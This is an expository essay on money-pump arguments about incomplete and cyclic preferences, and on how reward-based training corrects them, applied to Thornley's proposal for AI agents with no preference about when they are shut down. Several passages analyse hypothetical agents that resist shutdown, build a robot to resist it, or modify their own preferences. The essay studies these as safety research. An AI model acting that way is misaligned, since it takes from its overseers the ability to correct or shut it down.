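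Thornley proposes giving AI systems preference gaps with no limit. People's gaps usually close if one option becomes bad enough. In Thornley's example, someone wavers between pistachio and mint ice cream but would choose the pistachio if the mint had raisins in it. Thornley's agent would lack a preference between an early and a late shutdown however much either future improved or worsened. If it judged each offer without considering its earlier choices, it might trade a late shutdown in which it makes $10 for an early shutdown, then trade the early shutdown for a late one in which it makes nothing. This pair of choices is no more likely with a wide gap than with a narrow one, but an unlimited gap puts no limit on how much the agent can lose. An agent with unlimited gaps therefore has a greater need for a rule for choosing when it has no preference.

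### Rules for choosing without a preference

The simplest rule is to keep what you have unless someone offers you something you prefer. The economist Truman Bewley and the AI researcher John Wentworth have both described agents that choose this way. Under this rule, the man would refuse the bakery when it was first offered, so the agency could never move him to A−. The rule protects him from loss in any series of swaps, as long as his preferences are acyclic. He only swaps for something he prefers, so a chain of swaps from A to A− would form a cycle with his preference for A over A−. He doesn't need to plan ahead or remember anything except what he currently holds.

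The rule does not protect Mr. S., who already follows it. He accepts only jobs he prefers to the one he has, and these switches lose him $75 a round.

The drawback for the man with a gap is that he misses a gain. When he has to swap to the bakery to reach A+, he refuses every time, so he does worse than someone who tosses a coin. Thornley mentions another drawback, which is that some menus have no obvious status quo. If the agency offers both contracts to a man who holds neither, the rule gives him no guidance. The rule also fits badly with the definition of preference as reliable choice, because a man who always keeps whichever contract he holds never chooses at random between the two, at least when he already holds one.

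Thornley's Caprice Rule lets an agent choose freely among options when it has no preference, but the agent must never take an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the first pump, the man can toss a coin over the bakery. If he accepts it, he has turned down A, so he must refuse A−. He ends up with A half the time and the bakery half the time, and the agency gets nothing. The rule also protects him when he starts with the bakery, because after refusing A+ he must refuse A as well. To follow the rule here, he only needs to remember what he has turned down.

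An agent with transitive preferences and enough foresight can always obey this rule without acting against a preference. Suppose he has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule would conflict with his preferences if he preferred X to Y, and so had to refuse Y, but also preferred Y to Z. Since his preferences are transitive, he would then prefer X to Z too. Both remaining options would be worse than X, so if he had looked ahead he would not have given up X to reach them. The rule therefore changes his choice only when he has no preference between the options.

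The Caprice Rule does not secure a gain that lies behind a swap. When he decides about the bakery, nobody has yet offered him A+, so he has not turned it down, and he can toss a coin and stay with A. To collect the gain, he has to think about whole plans. Petersen's rule, dynamic strong maximality, makes him do this at every step:

1. List the plans that are still available, and strike out each plan whose outcome he disprefers to the outcome of another. Strike out any plan that he regards as exactly equal to one already removed.
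2. From the plans that remain, choose any that was not already worse than another plan at an earlier step.

In the first pump, he starts with three plans, leading to A, B and A−. He rules out A− because he prefers A, and may choose either of the others. If he goes to the bakery, he can then stay there or take A−. He has no preference between these, so the first step of the rule would allow both. The second step excludes A−, because it was worse than A when he began. If the swap can instead lead to a gain, his plans lead to A, B and A+. He rules out A, accepts the bakery, and then either keeps it or takes A+.

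Petersen proves that when outcomes are certain, an agent following this rule never finishes with something it disprefers to another outcome it could have reached. This holds whether the agent picks its favourite available plan afresh at each step or uses backward induction. Without the second part of the rule, an agent using backward induction could finish with such an outcome, because backward induction compares only the options that remain at each point. The rule requires more than the Caprice Rule does, since the agent must know which offers will follow and remember which plans it has already ruled out. But it only breaks ties and never makes the agent choose against a preference.

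Resolute choice gives an agent the same protection but requires it to plan only once. The agent surveys all the offers at the start, picks a plan whose outcome it does not disprefer to any other plan's, and carries it out. The man might plan to keep A, or to move to Lisbon and stay there. He needs foresight when he makes the plan, and after that he only has to remember it.

If the man tosses a coin wherever a rule leaves him free, the two simplest pumps affect him as follows:

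| Way of choosing | A− after a swap | A+ behind a swap | Memory | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh coin toss each time | Ends with A− one time in four | Misses the gain one time in two | None | None |
| Keep what you have | Safe | Always misses the gain | Current contract | None |
| Caprice Rule | Safe | Misses the gain one time in two | Contracts turned down | None in these cases |
| Dynamic strong maximality | Safe | Safe | Plans already ruled out | All later offers |
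| Resolute choice | Safe | Safe | The chosen plan | All later offers, at the start |

An agent with gaps thus needs only very simple rules to defend itself against traders. It has to plan ahead only to avoid missing gains. These rules make some of the man's choices predictable, since after giving up A he will always keep the bakery rather than take A−. This raises a further worry, known as trammelling, that an agent following such a rule might come to behave as if it no longer had gaps.

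### The case for completeness

Gustafsson argues that rational preferences have no gaps, and that a rational agent cannot use these rules to excuse them. The argument begins with the first pump, though Gustafsson thinks it a poor scheme for exploiting anyone. Accepting both swaps is irrational because the man pays for something he could have kept for free. If his beliefs and preferences are rational, one of the two choices must be irrational. Gustafsson says it cannot be the second, because by then A is no longer available and the man has no preference between the bakery and A−. If he refused A− because he used to have A, he would be basing his choice on a sunk cost.

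The first swap must then be the mistake. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent does afterwards. The man should therefore refuse the bakery even if he would have stayed there. More generally, he should not give up an option for a choice that might leave him with a worse version of it, unless that choice also includes something he prefers.

A man who is cautious in this way escapes the first pump. Gustafsson devised another series of offers, the Precaution Money Pump, that turns the caution against him. He starts with A, and the agency will make up to four offers:

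1. The teaching job at £50 a year less.
2. The teaching job at £100 a year less.
3. The bakery at full pay.
4. The bakery at £50 a year less.

The offers end if he accepts one, and he keeps A if he refuses all four. Suppose his preference gap is wide enough that none of these pay cuts gives him a preference between teaching and baking.

He reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where he might keep A or take the worse bakery contract, because he has no preference between them. At the third, he can have the bakery at full pay. Refusing might leave him with the bakery at £50 less and could not get him anything he prefers, so, being cautious, he accepts. At the second, he is therefore in effect choosing between teaching at £100 less and the bakery at full pay, and he might take either. At the first, he can accept teaching at £50 less. If he refuses, he might end up teaching at £100 less and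 could not end up with anything he prefers to the first offer. He therefore accepts it and loses £50 a year in a job he already had at full pay.

Unlike the first pump, this one doesn't depend on luck. A man who accepts Gustafsson's principle of caution has to pay, just as Mr. S. does in the Upfront Money Pump. If his gap persists as small payments add up, the agency can extend the series backwards and demand a large sum at the start. Gustafsson has to assume that the gap remains when either option is made worse, since the first two offers worsen the teaching job and the fourth worsens the bakery. The justification is that someone perplexed about how two options compare should be perplexed in both directions.

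The weak point is the fourth offer, which the man reaches only if he has refused the bakery at full pay. The Caprice Rule then forbids him to take the bakery at £50 less, so he can safely refuse the third offer. The same rule stops him from accepting teaching at £100 less after refusing it at £50 less. He can refuse all four offers and keep A without ever turning down a job he prefers to the one he holds.

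Gustafsson considers a similar objection about tie-breaking. If the man is certain that he would follow some rule at the later choice, he seems to have no reason to be cautious at the earlier one. Gustafsson answers that his argument does not depend on what the man expects to do. The objection succeeds only if it would be irrational for the man to break his rule at the later choice. That contradicts the principle Gustafsson relies on throughout, that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still available. The case for completeness rests on this principle, so someone who thinks that options an agent has already turned down can affect what it should do next has no reason to accept the conclusion.

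*Money-Pump Arguments* defines a preference as a disposition to rank two options in one's mind if one compares them. A designer of AI systems who defines preferences by behaviour could object that the argument does not apply to those systems. Gustafsson's newer paper, *A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness*, uses "preference" in the sense of choice. Thornley cites both works as a challenge to agents with preference gaps.

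If the man has a gap under the choice-based definition, he sometimes picks the bakery over A and sometimes picks A− over the bakery. If these chances are the same in every sequence of offers, he will sometimes make both choices in a row, giving up A and ending up with A−. But the definition concerns what he would choose between two options, and it need not determine what he would choose after turning down a third. He can toss a coin between the bakery and A− when these are the only contracts he has ever seen, and reliably keep the bakery when he has just given up A.

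### Possible is enough for a designer

Thornley does not try to refute Gustafsson's account of rationality. Even if it is irrational to let past options affect a present choice, someone building an AI system only has to ask whether an agent can make a plan and keep to it, and it obviously can. If training can produce such an agent, money pumps give the agent no reason to close its preference gaps in advance.

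This reply is good enough for a designer, because a system that refuses the agency's second offer keeps the £50 even if philosophers object to its reasons. But although an agent with gaps could protect itself, it doesn't follow that training will produce an agent with the necessary rule, or that the agent will keep the rule as it learns. An agent might also stop losing money by coming to rank teaching above baking.

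Gustafsson finds six versions of resolute choice in the literature and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. In the version most useful to an agent with preference gaps, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. Gustafsson concedes that if rationality required this, the argument for completeness would fail. But the approach does not help Mr. S. in the Upfront Money Pump, because there he prefers to depart from the plan of keeping his job.

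Gustafsson objects that abandoning such a plan does not seem irrational. Suppose the man plans to keep A and reaches the fourth offer. When he made the plan, his reason for not aiming for the worse bakery contract was that he could have the bakery at full pay. That option is now gone, so he no longer has that reason. Gustafsson may be right, but this would only make it permissible for the man to take the worse contract, and he is equally free to refuse it. An agent that always refuses keeps its money without choosing against any preference.

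### What a plan can do for a cyclic agent

Thornley's reply seems to protect cycles as well. Foresight alone doesn't save Mr. S. from the Upfront Money Pump, but if he also resolved at the start to refuse all three offers, he would keep the full professorship for free. Gustafsson accepts that this would block the pump but denies that it is a rational way to choose. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* similarly objects that the victim of the classic pump could plan for all the offers at once.

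The difficulty for Mr. S. is deciding which plan to adopt. He can reach four outcomes, and he likes each of them less than another:

| Planned outcome | Outcome he prefers to it | Offer he must refuse although he prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Full professorship, free | Assistant professorship | Assistant professorship |
| Associate professorship | Full professorship, free | Full professorship for $25 |
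| Assistant professorship | Associate professorship | Associate professorship |
| Full professorship for $25 | Full professorship, free | None |

If he follows dynamic strong maximality, he rules out all four plans and has nothing left to choose. The man facing the Precaution Money Pump rules out only the three contracts with pay cuts, so he can still keep A or take the bakery at full pay. With finitely many outcomes, acyclic preferences always leave at least one plan to choose, for the same reason that they always leave an acceptable option on a menu.

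The last column of the table shows a second problem. Every plan that saves Mr. S. the $25 requires him to refuse something he prefers to what the plan will give him. The plan in which he pays is the only one that doesn't. The Caprice Rule has the same problem. It would stop the department head's trades after one payment, but only by making Mr. S. turn down the full professorship, which he prefers to the associate professorship he then holds. The argument that the rule never requires such a refusal assumed transitive preferences, which Mr. S. does not have.

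Resolve can still help Mr. S. despite these problems. Gustafsson describes a more forgiving test for choosing among outcomes that form a cycle. It rules out an option only if some other option is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. The full professorship for $25 fails this test because the free one is better and is also preferred to the associate professorship. All three jobs pass when they come without a fee, so Mr. S. could pick any of them, stick to his plan, and never pay. An agent can also have a good plan despite a cycle. If Mr. S. had the further option of a full professorship at $8,000, and preferred it to everything else, he could plan to take it.

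So resolve can protect both kinds of agent, but Mr. S. needs a special test to choose his plan and must then override a preference to stick to it. He might find it easier to change his preferences when he adopts the plan, so that the assistant professorship no longer tempts him. Gustafsson regards this as a victory for the money-pump argument, since Mr. S. avoids exploitation only by giving up the preferences that made him exploitable. The man with the two job offers can keep his money without closing the gap in his preferences between Leeds and Lisbon.

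## How gaps can produce exploitable choices under uncertainty

Petersen's proof covers only choices in which the agent knows what it will get, as the man choosing between Leeds and Lisbon always knew which contract he would get. An agent choosing between gambles also needs a rule that turns its preferences between prizes into preferences between gambles. Some natural rules make its preferences between gambles intransitive, even when those between prizes are transitive.

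### Twenty dollars on a sealed box

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) posed a problem now known as opaque sweetening. The version in Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* has two sealed boxes, one with a voucher for a skiing holiday and the other with one for a beach holiday. A fair coin toss determined which voucher went in which box, and the Larger box comes with an extra $20. A prizewinner must pick a box without knowing how the coin landed. She has a preference gap between the holidays, and $20 is not enough to close it.

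| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

One answer is that she should take the Larger box, because both boxes give her an even chance of each holiday and only the Larger one adds $20. Hare supports this by imagining the vouchers in the Larger box swapped, so that it holds the beach holiday on heads and the skiing holiday on tails. It would then be better than the Regular box however the coin landed. Since the coin is fair, the swap should not matter to her.

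Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, defends stochastic dominance, a general rule with the same result. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as each prize, and a higher chance for some prize. The Larger box stochastically dominates the Regular one. Gustafsson and a co-author also defend this answer, using transitivity as one of their premises.

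The other answer is that she has no more reason to rank the boxes than to rank the holidays. If the coin landed heads, she is choosing between skiing with $20 and the beach, and if it landed tails, between the beach with $20 and skiing. She has no preference in either case, so she already knows that she does not prefer what is in the Larger box to what is in the Regular one. Doody's Never Worse Principle generalises this reasoning. One option is never worse than another if, in every possible outcome, the agent does not prefer what the other option would have given it. An agent should not disprefer an option that is never worse.

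Doody reports Hare's reply that the $20 gives the prizewinner a reason to take the Larger box, and that anything that counts in favour of the Regular box counts equally in favour of the Larger one.

### How the Never Worse Principle breaks transitivity

Doody (2019) argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys the Never Worse Principle. The argument, which the later chapter restates, uses two buttons instead of the boxes. A fair coin has landed out of sight. Pressing the skiing button wins the skiing holiday if the coin landed heads, and not pressing it wins the same holiday if the coin landed tails. Pressing the beach button wins the beach holiday on tails, and not pressing it wins that holiday on heads.

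| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Press neither | Beach | Skiing |
| Press only the skiing button | Both holidays | Nothing |
| Press both | Skiing | Beach |

Assume that having one holiday does not change what the other is worth to her. If she presses the skiing button rather than no button, she gains the skiing holiday on heads and loses it on tails. Heads and tails are equally likely, so she should be indifferent. If she then presses the beach button as well, she loses the beach holiday on heads and gains it on tails, so she should be indifferent again. She never has to weigh skiing against the beach, so her preference gap does not affect either comparison.

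Pressing neither button gives her what the Regular box does. Pressing both gives her what the Larger box would without its $20. By transitivity, she is indifferent between the Regular box and the Larger box without its $20, so adding the $20 should make her prefer the Larger box. The Never Worse Principle rules out that preference.

Neither box is ever worse than the other, so she has no preference between them, and the violation is not a cycle. But it can involve two definite preferences. Pressing only the skiing button gives her an all-or-nothing ticket, a gamble that pays both holidays or nothing. By the button argument, she prefers the Larger box with $20 to the ticket with $10, and the ticket with $10 to the Regular box. Yet she wavers between the two boxes, like the diner who wavers between onions and mushrooms.

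Doody concludes that such an agent is open to a money pump, and that this pump is a more serious argument for transitivity than the existing pump is for completeness. An example suggests why. Suppose she holds the Larger box with $20 and a trader offers her the Regular box for it. If she decides by tossing a coin, she accepts half the time. When she does, the trader offers her the all-or-nothing ticket with $1, then the Larger box with $2. She prefers each to what she holds, so she accepts both trades and ends up with her original box and $18 less. If the trader had offered the Larger box with $2 straight after the Regular box, she would have tossed a coin again, and the scheme would have worked only one time in four.

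She can still protect herself by keeping what she has, since she would then refuse the first swap. But once she has given up the Larger box with its $20, the Caprice Rule requires her to refuse the ticket with $1, because she likes it less than what she gave up. She prefers that ticket to the Regular box she now holds, so the rule makes her act against a preference, which it never required of the man with the job offers.

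### When a rule for gambles creates a cycle

A defender of the Never Worse Principle could retreat to a weaker version, which Doody considers, that applies only when an option is never worse than another and is more likely than not to be better. Suppose the prizewinner can either pay $2.50 for the Larger box with its $20 or roll a die. If she rolls a one, she gets the Regular box. Otherwise, she gets the Larger box with its $20 for free. Rolling the die is never worse than paying, and it leaves her better off five times in six. Doody shows that the reasoning about the buttons, together with transitivity, still requires her to pay.

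If an agent always preferred an option that is never worse and likely to be better, its preferences could form a true cycle. Thornley gives an example with three equally likely events and a money-making agent that has no preference between early and late shutdown.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, early | $3, early | $3, early |
| B | $2, early | $2, early | $5, late |
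| C | $1, early | $4, late | $4, late |
| D | $3, late | $3, late | $3, late |
| E | $5, early | $2, late | $2, late |
| F | $4, early | $4, early | $1, late |

Gamble A pays $1 more than B in the first two events. In the third, the agent has no preference between their outcomes because the shutdown times differ, so it prefers A to B overall. It likewise prefers each gamble to the one below it, and F to A, because the preferred gamble is better in two of the three events and not worse in the other. An agent with these preferences would be as easy to exploit as Mr. S.

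Thornley expects competent agents to avoid cycles and therefore not to follow this rule. The proof then shows that they would have no preference between any two gambles that share some but not all of their possible shutdown times, such as A and B. Here the pressure against cycles leaves the agent with fewer preferences, and so with more gaps. An agent could also escape the cycle by preferring one of early or late shutdown to the other, but it doesn't have to.

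### A game made of two trades nobody prefers

An agent with gaps who takes the $20 can still face other difficulties. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* describes Mira, who collects both. She has a preference gap between keeping what she owns and giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, and another between keeping what she owns and giving up two matchsticks for four marbles. In what Lederman calls the Hard Game, someone offers to toss a coin and make one trade on heads and the other on tails. On average she gains one marble and one matchstick, but she prefers neither possible result to what she already has.

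Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance implies that she should not prefer the game. It requires an agent that prefers one gamble to another to prefer some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. This is less demanding than the Never Worse Principle, because the two prizes can come from different outcomes of the coin flip. Negative Dominance permits the prizewinner to take the $20, since she prefers skiing with $20 to skiing without it.

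The conflict is with Independence, one of the two conditions about gambles in the standard theory. If an agent prefers one lottery to another, Independence requires it to keep that preference when each is mixed, in the same proportions, with a common third lottery. The same holds for indifference. Suppose that Mira values each extra marble or matchstick as much as the last and neither likes nor dislikes risk. Lederman's argument then runs as follows:

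1. A coin toss to win or lose four matchsticks is worth nothing to her, and neither is a toss to win or lose four marbles. By Independence, a four-sided die that gives each of these four results an equal chance is worth nothing either.
2. Now improve two faces of the die. When she loses four matchsticks, she also gets four marbles, and when she loses four marbles, she also gets four matchsticks. She prefers rolling this die to keeping what she has.
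3. Two faces of the improved die give her four marbles, one for free and one for four matchsticks. An even chance of these is worth the same to her as four marbles for two matchsticks. Similarly, the other two faces are together worth four matchsticks for two marbles.
4. By Independence, the improved die is worth the same as the Hard Game, so she must prefer the Hard Game to what she has.

Lederman (2023) develops the formal version in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. The conflict would disappear if Mira had no gaps. If she valued every matchstick at a and every marble at b, the two trades would be worth 4a − 2b and 4b − 2a. Their sum, 2a + 2b, is positive, so she would prefer to make at least one of the trades.

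Mira can satisfy Independence and keep her gaps by using several utility functions and preferring one gamble to another only when every function ranks it higher. Suppose one function values a marble at three matchsticks and another values a matchstick at three marbles. They rank each trade differently, but both favour the Hard Game. Lederman finds it odd that she would prefer a game when she prefers none of its prizes. She could instead keep Negative Dominance and give up Independence. Lederman shows that this is compatible with stochastic dominance and with ordinary averages whenever Mira can rank all the prizes in a game, but does not choose between the two approaches.

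### A neutral agent that changes its mind

Thornley gives up Independence. The proposed agent is neutral, which means that it never pays to make shutdown at one time more likely than at another. It compares two lotteries separately for each possible time of shutdown and ignores how likely each time is. If the two sealed boxes held an early and a late shutdown instead of holidays, it would take the extra $20, because the Larger box pays more at either time. The agent's trouble comes when lotteries are mixed. Thornley's example uses three lotteries over how much money it makes:

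| Lottery | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| X | $1, with 80% probability | $6, with 20% probability |
| Y | $1, with 20% probability | $5, with 80% probability |
| Z | Never | $1, with certainty |

The agent prefers X to Y because they pay the same if shutdown comes early and X pays $1 more if it comes late. Choosing Y would give up that dollar to make a late shutdown more likely. Suppose a fair coin gives the agent Z on tails, and either X or Y on heads. The mixture with X gives a 10% chance of a late shutdown with $6 and a 50% chance of one with $1, so the average payout when shutdown comes late is (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1)/0.6, or about $1.83. The mixture with Y gives a 40% chance of a late shutdown with $5 and a 50% chance of one with $1, so the average is (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1)/0.9, or about $2.78. Early shutdown pays $1 either way, so the agent prefers the mixture with Y, which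 violates Independence.

Gustafsson also offers a money-pump argument for Independence, and a pump is easy to build from Thornley's numbers. Suppose the agent holds the mixture of Y and Z. A trader offers to let it swap Y for X for free if the coin lands heads. The agent foresees that it would accept, which would in effect leave it with the mixture of X and Z. It prefers to pay the trader 40 cents now to withdraw the offer. Thornley's agent adds up its average earnings for each time of shutdown. If a dollar counts equally at both times, paying gives it 0.60 + 2.38 = 2.98, while not paying gives it 1 + 1.83 = 2.83. The agent therefore pays, and ends up with the mixture it already had and 40 cents less.

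The agent could have kept its money by refusing the swap. But once the coin lands heads, it prefers X to Y, so refusing would mean overriding a preference, as Mr. S. does when he sticks to a plan. The usual defences of a preference gap apply only to choices in which the agent has no preference, so they do not help here.

The agent might therefore change its preferences, a danger Thornley recognises. If it came to prefer Y to X, it would resist shutdown whenever resisting gave it Y and allowing shutdown gave it X. Thornley replies that AI systems will probably find it difficult and resource-intensive to change their own preferences, and that people can make it more so. A neutral agent would also use the method that took the fewest resources, because it would not spend more to hide what it was doing from people who might shut it down. Those people could then notice and intervene.

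Thornley adds that the most attractive change would be fairly harmless. A neutral agent cares how good its late futures are on average, not how likely they are. It could hardly do better than to shut itself down immediately after any news except the very best, so that almost all its remaining late futures would be excellent.

Whether a cost prevents this behaviour depends on how large the cost is relative to the gain. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if a coin lands heads. The robot raises the agent's average earnings from $2.50 to $3.33 if shutdown comes late and leaves them at $2 if it comes early. The agent builds the robot if it is free, but not if it costs $1. If a dollar again counts equally at both times, the agent would build it at any cost below about 42 cents. Thornley's reply also concerns an agent that changes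 itself, and the difficulty of self-modification does not stop developers from retraining the agent from outside.

### Repairs that leave the gap open

Selection pressure against cycles and violations of Independence can thus act indirectly on preference gaps, but agents can also avoid these violations without closing their gaps. The prizewinner can restore transitivity by giving up the Never Worse Principle and taking the $20, while still wavering between skiing and the beach. Mira can satisfy Independence by giving up Negative Dominance and playing the Hard Game, while still wavering over each trade. Neither change lets a trader exploit them, so selection that acts only on losses would not favor closing their gaps over changing how they handle gambles.

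The same repair would be less desirable in an agent built to allow shutdown. Suppose the agent adopts Mira's method and prefers one lottery to another only when all its utility functions rank it higher. To have no preference between early and late shutdown, however much money is at stake, it needs some functions that add an enormous bonus for early shutdown and others that add one for late shutdown. Thornley's paperclip maker can resist shutdown by sacrificing a paperclip to make late shutdown more likely. Resisting ranks higher on the functions that favour late shutdown but lower on those that favour early shutdown, so the agent has no preference between resisting and allowing shutdown, and will sometimes resist. It satisfies Independence and still has its preference gaps, but it is no longer neutral.

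## What reward-based training corrects in each case

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different choices, receives a reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned more than its average reward. Training therefore won't correct a choice that loses money if the agent never tries anything else.

The claim that training removes cycles "faster" than gaps can mean that cycles cause losses more often, that they cause larger losses, or that training corrects the responsible choices more strongly for each pound lost. In a simple example, cycles cause more frequent and larger losses, but training corrects the responsible choices less strongly for each pound lost.

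### Eleven times the loss and about the same push

In this example with invented numbers, training gives the man with two job offers a reward of 1 for the teaching job at full pay, 1 for the bakery, and 1 − d for the teaching job at reduced pay. He starts with the teaching job at full pay and swaps it for the bakery with probability p. If he does, he then swaps the bakery for the teaching job at reduced pay with probability q. He ends up on reduced pay with probability pq, so his expected reward is 1 − pqd. If he decides each swap by tossing a coin, he loses d/4 on average.

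Many learning systems store the tendency to make a choice as a number called a logit. With a logit of 0 the agent makes the choice half the time, with 2.2 about 90% of the time, and with 4.6 about 99% of the time. A policy-gradient algorithm estimates how much the expected reward would change if a logit rose slightly, then moves the logit in the direction that increases the reward. The size of this adjustment is the probability of the choice multiplied by the difference between its average result and the agent's overall average. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the general formula, which also multiplies by how often the agent is in that situation.

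When the man accepts the bakery contract, his average reward is 1 − d/2, compared with 1 − d/4 overall. Accepting is therefore d/4 worse than average, and he does it half the time, so the push against it is d/8. Once he holds the contract, accepting the pay cut is d/2 worse than his average at that point. He reaches that point half the time and then accepts half the time, so the push against accepting the pay cut is also d/8.

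Mr. S. receives a reward of 1 whichever professorship he ends up with, minus any fees. The department head makes three offers, each costing e, and Mr. S. accepts each with probability 0.9, so he pays 2.7e on average. Accepting an offer costs only 0.1e more than his average of 0.9e per offer, so the push against each acceptance is 0.9 × 0.1e, or 0.09e.

| | Gap | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing something | 25% | 99.9% |
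| Average loss | 0.25d | 2.7e |
| Push on each choice | 0.125d | 0.09e |
| Total push | 0.25d | 0.27e |
| Total push per unit of loss | 1 | 0.1 |

If d and e are equal, the cycle loses about eleven times as much as the gap, but the total pushes are nearly the same. Mr. S. refuses so rarely that training has few refusals to compare with his acceptances.

The pushes also change during training. The next table shows how long each agent's average loss takes to fall to a half, a tenth and a hundredth of its starting value. The times are for an idealized case where d and e are equal and training adjusts each choice separately, in many tiny steps. The unit of time is arbitrary but the same for both agents.

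| Average loss falls to | Time for the gap | Time for the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 6 | 14 |
| One tenth | 32 | 28 |
| One hundredth | 244 | 133 |

Even in this small example, which flaw training removes faster depends on how much of the loss has to be removed. The loss from the preference gap halves sooner, but its last traces take longer to disappear. The man with the gap loses money only if he accepts both swaps, so as he accepts either one less often, training pushes less strongly against the other. Mr. S.'s three choices each cost him a fee regardless of the others, so correcting one does not slow the correction of the rest.

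Suppose that d and e are both 0.1 and that a developer, instead of adjusting agents, keeps those that earn the most and replaces the rest. The man earns 0.975 on average and Mr. S. earns 0.73, so the developer replaces Mr. S. first, whether or not he ever refuses an offer. Replacement depends on how much each agent loses, while gradient training also depends on how often the agent explores alternatives.

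### Certainty protects a cycle

Using a probability of 0.9 makes training look faster than it would be for a stronger preference. Strictly speaking, Mr. S. prefers one job to another only if he always chooses it, and then the push against his choice is zero. Systems that use logits can get close to a probability of 1 but can't reach it, because that would need an infinite logit. In the example, lowering an acceptance rate from 90% to 50% takes about 13 units of time. Starting from 99%, it takes 108, and from 99.9%, about 1,013. Mr. S. therefore loses more and takes longer to correct when he follows his cycle more reliably.

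Real training also works from samples. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a common method that samples several answers to a question and scores each against the others. Suppose such a method samples eight of Mr. S.'s responses to one offer. If he accepts 90% of the time, all eight responses will be acceptances in 43% of samples, and this rises to 92% if he accepts 99% of the time. Eight identical responses earn the same reward, so the rewards produce no change. A man who decides by coin toss gives eight identical responses less than 1% of the time.

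*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the starting probability matters by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about forty training steps and then learned it. A smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned it. Refusing an offer takes much less luck than producing a whole sentence, so these percentages do not carry over to Mr. S. Clay and colleagues also found that a reward with partial credit for near misses can teach a model behaviour it almost never shows at first. A reward that subtracts every fee separately gives Mr. S. some partial credit, but he still has to refuse an offer sometimes to earn it.

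A different algorithm can more quickly correct a poor choice that an agent makes almost every time. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) consider an agent with three options that give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. It starts by choosing the best option 1% of the time and the worst 94% of the time. Ordinary policy gradient needed more than 7,000 updates to escape from poor choices, partly because bad alternatives lower the agent's average reward and make a mediocre favourite look better than it is. Mei and Osband's method escaped much sooner by giving more weight to choices that are both better than average and surprising. They prove that it finds the best choices in simple settings, but give an example in which it can fail when the agent uses the same parameters in different situations.

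Developers can also reward randomness itself, so that the agent keeps trying alternatives. This speeds up learning but biases the result, because the agent still sometimes picks a worse option. It also makes a cycle easier to correct but all the agent's preferences less reliable.

### Which swap the agent stops making

Training that stops the man's losses can also close his gap. Suppose first that he has no memory, so his choice between two contracts depends only on what they are. Training can then stop the losses by driving either p or q to zero. If p goes to zero, he always chooses teaching over the bakery, so he now prefers teaching. If q goes to zero, he always chooses the bakery over teaching at reduced pay, so a pay cut of that size is now enough to make him prefer the bakery. Either way, the gap closes, at least for that pay cut.

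If he remembers his past choices, he can keep his preference gap by following the Caprice Rule, which forbids him to swap the bakery for the worse teaching contract only if he has already given up the better one. A money pump penalizes only the choice he makes after giving up the better contract, so if training adjusts his behavior in each situation separately, he can still choose either the bakery or the worse contract in other situations.

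But the pump also penalizes his first swap, from teaching to the bakery, although that swap does no harm if he refuses the second. The penalty doesn't indicate which of the two choices he should change. Training pushes against the two swaps in the ratio (1 − p) to (1 − q), so it pushes harder against the one he already refuses more often.

His starting habits therefore determine how much training changes each probability. If he starts by accepting each swap half the time, both probabilities fall together. By the time he accepts the second swap only 1% of the time, he also leaves teaching for the bakery only 1% of the time, which is close to a preference for teaching. If he instead starts by accepting the first swap 90% of the time and the second 50%, he still accepts the first about 81% of the time when the second has fallen to 1%. He has learned to protect himself without settling on one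 job. If the starting habits were reversed, he would learn to stay in teaching but would hardly learn to refuse the bad second swap.

What training corrects also depends on the mix of offers. Suppose half of the training episodes start him with the bakery job, then offer him teaching, followed by a worse bakery contract. If his choice between the two full-pay jobs does not depend on which he holds, and he is equally likely to accept either pay cut, training's pushes on that choice cancel, and it corrects only the swaps to lower pay. A developer who wanted to keep the preference gap could arrange this balance, but ordinary training does not guarantee it.

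Large neural networks are a harder case, because they use the same parameters for many situations. What the man learns from giving up the better contract may carry over to cases where he never held it, which would close the gap even though he has a memory. The lesson may also carry over to larger pay cuts that no trader ever offered him.

### A reward already ranks the jobs

An ordinary reward assigns a number to the bakery, so it may teach the man to rank the bakery against every teaching salary even if he never faces a pump. In the example, if he tossed a coin in a single choice between the bakery and teaching at reduced pay, he would lose d/2 on average, and training would push against the worse contract by d/4, twice its push on either swap in the pump.

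The same feature of rewards works against cycles. If Mr. S.'s reward were his salary, he would lose $500 whenever he chose the full professorship over the associate one, even with no department head exploiting him. Developers often train language models on a reward that they estimate from people's comparisons of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as compressing many considerations into one number. The standard reward model gives each answer a score and predicts people's choices from the difference in scores. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) notes that raters with different views can produce intransitive preferences as a group, and that such a model cannot reproduce them. Any cycle in the raters' comparisons is therefore lost when the reward is estimated, before the language model is trained on it.

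In reinforcement learning theory, an agent that can always tell what situation it is in has at least one best strategy that never chooses at random. Thornley therefore warns that an agent trained until it can do no better may end up with complete preferences. It may also keep choosing at random between options that earn exactly the same reward, since training does not reinforce one over the other. If the agent cannot tell some situations apart, every best strategy may involve randomness, and Thornley's method for creating preference gaps relies on this.

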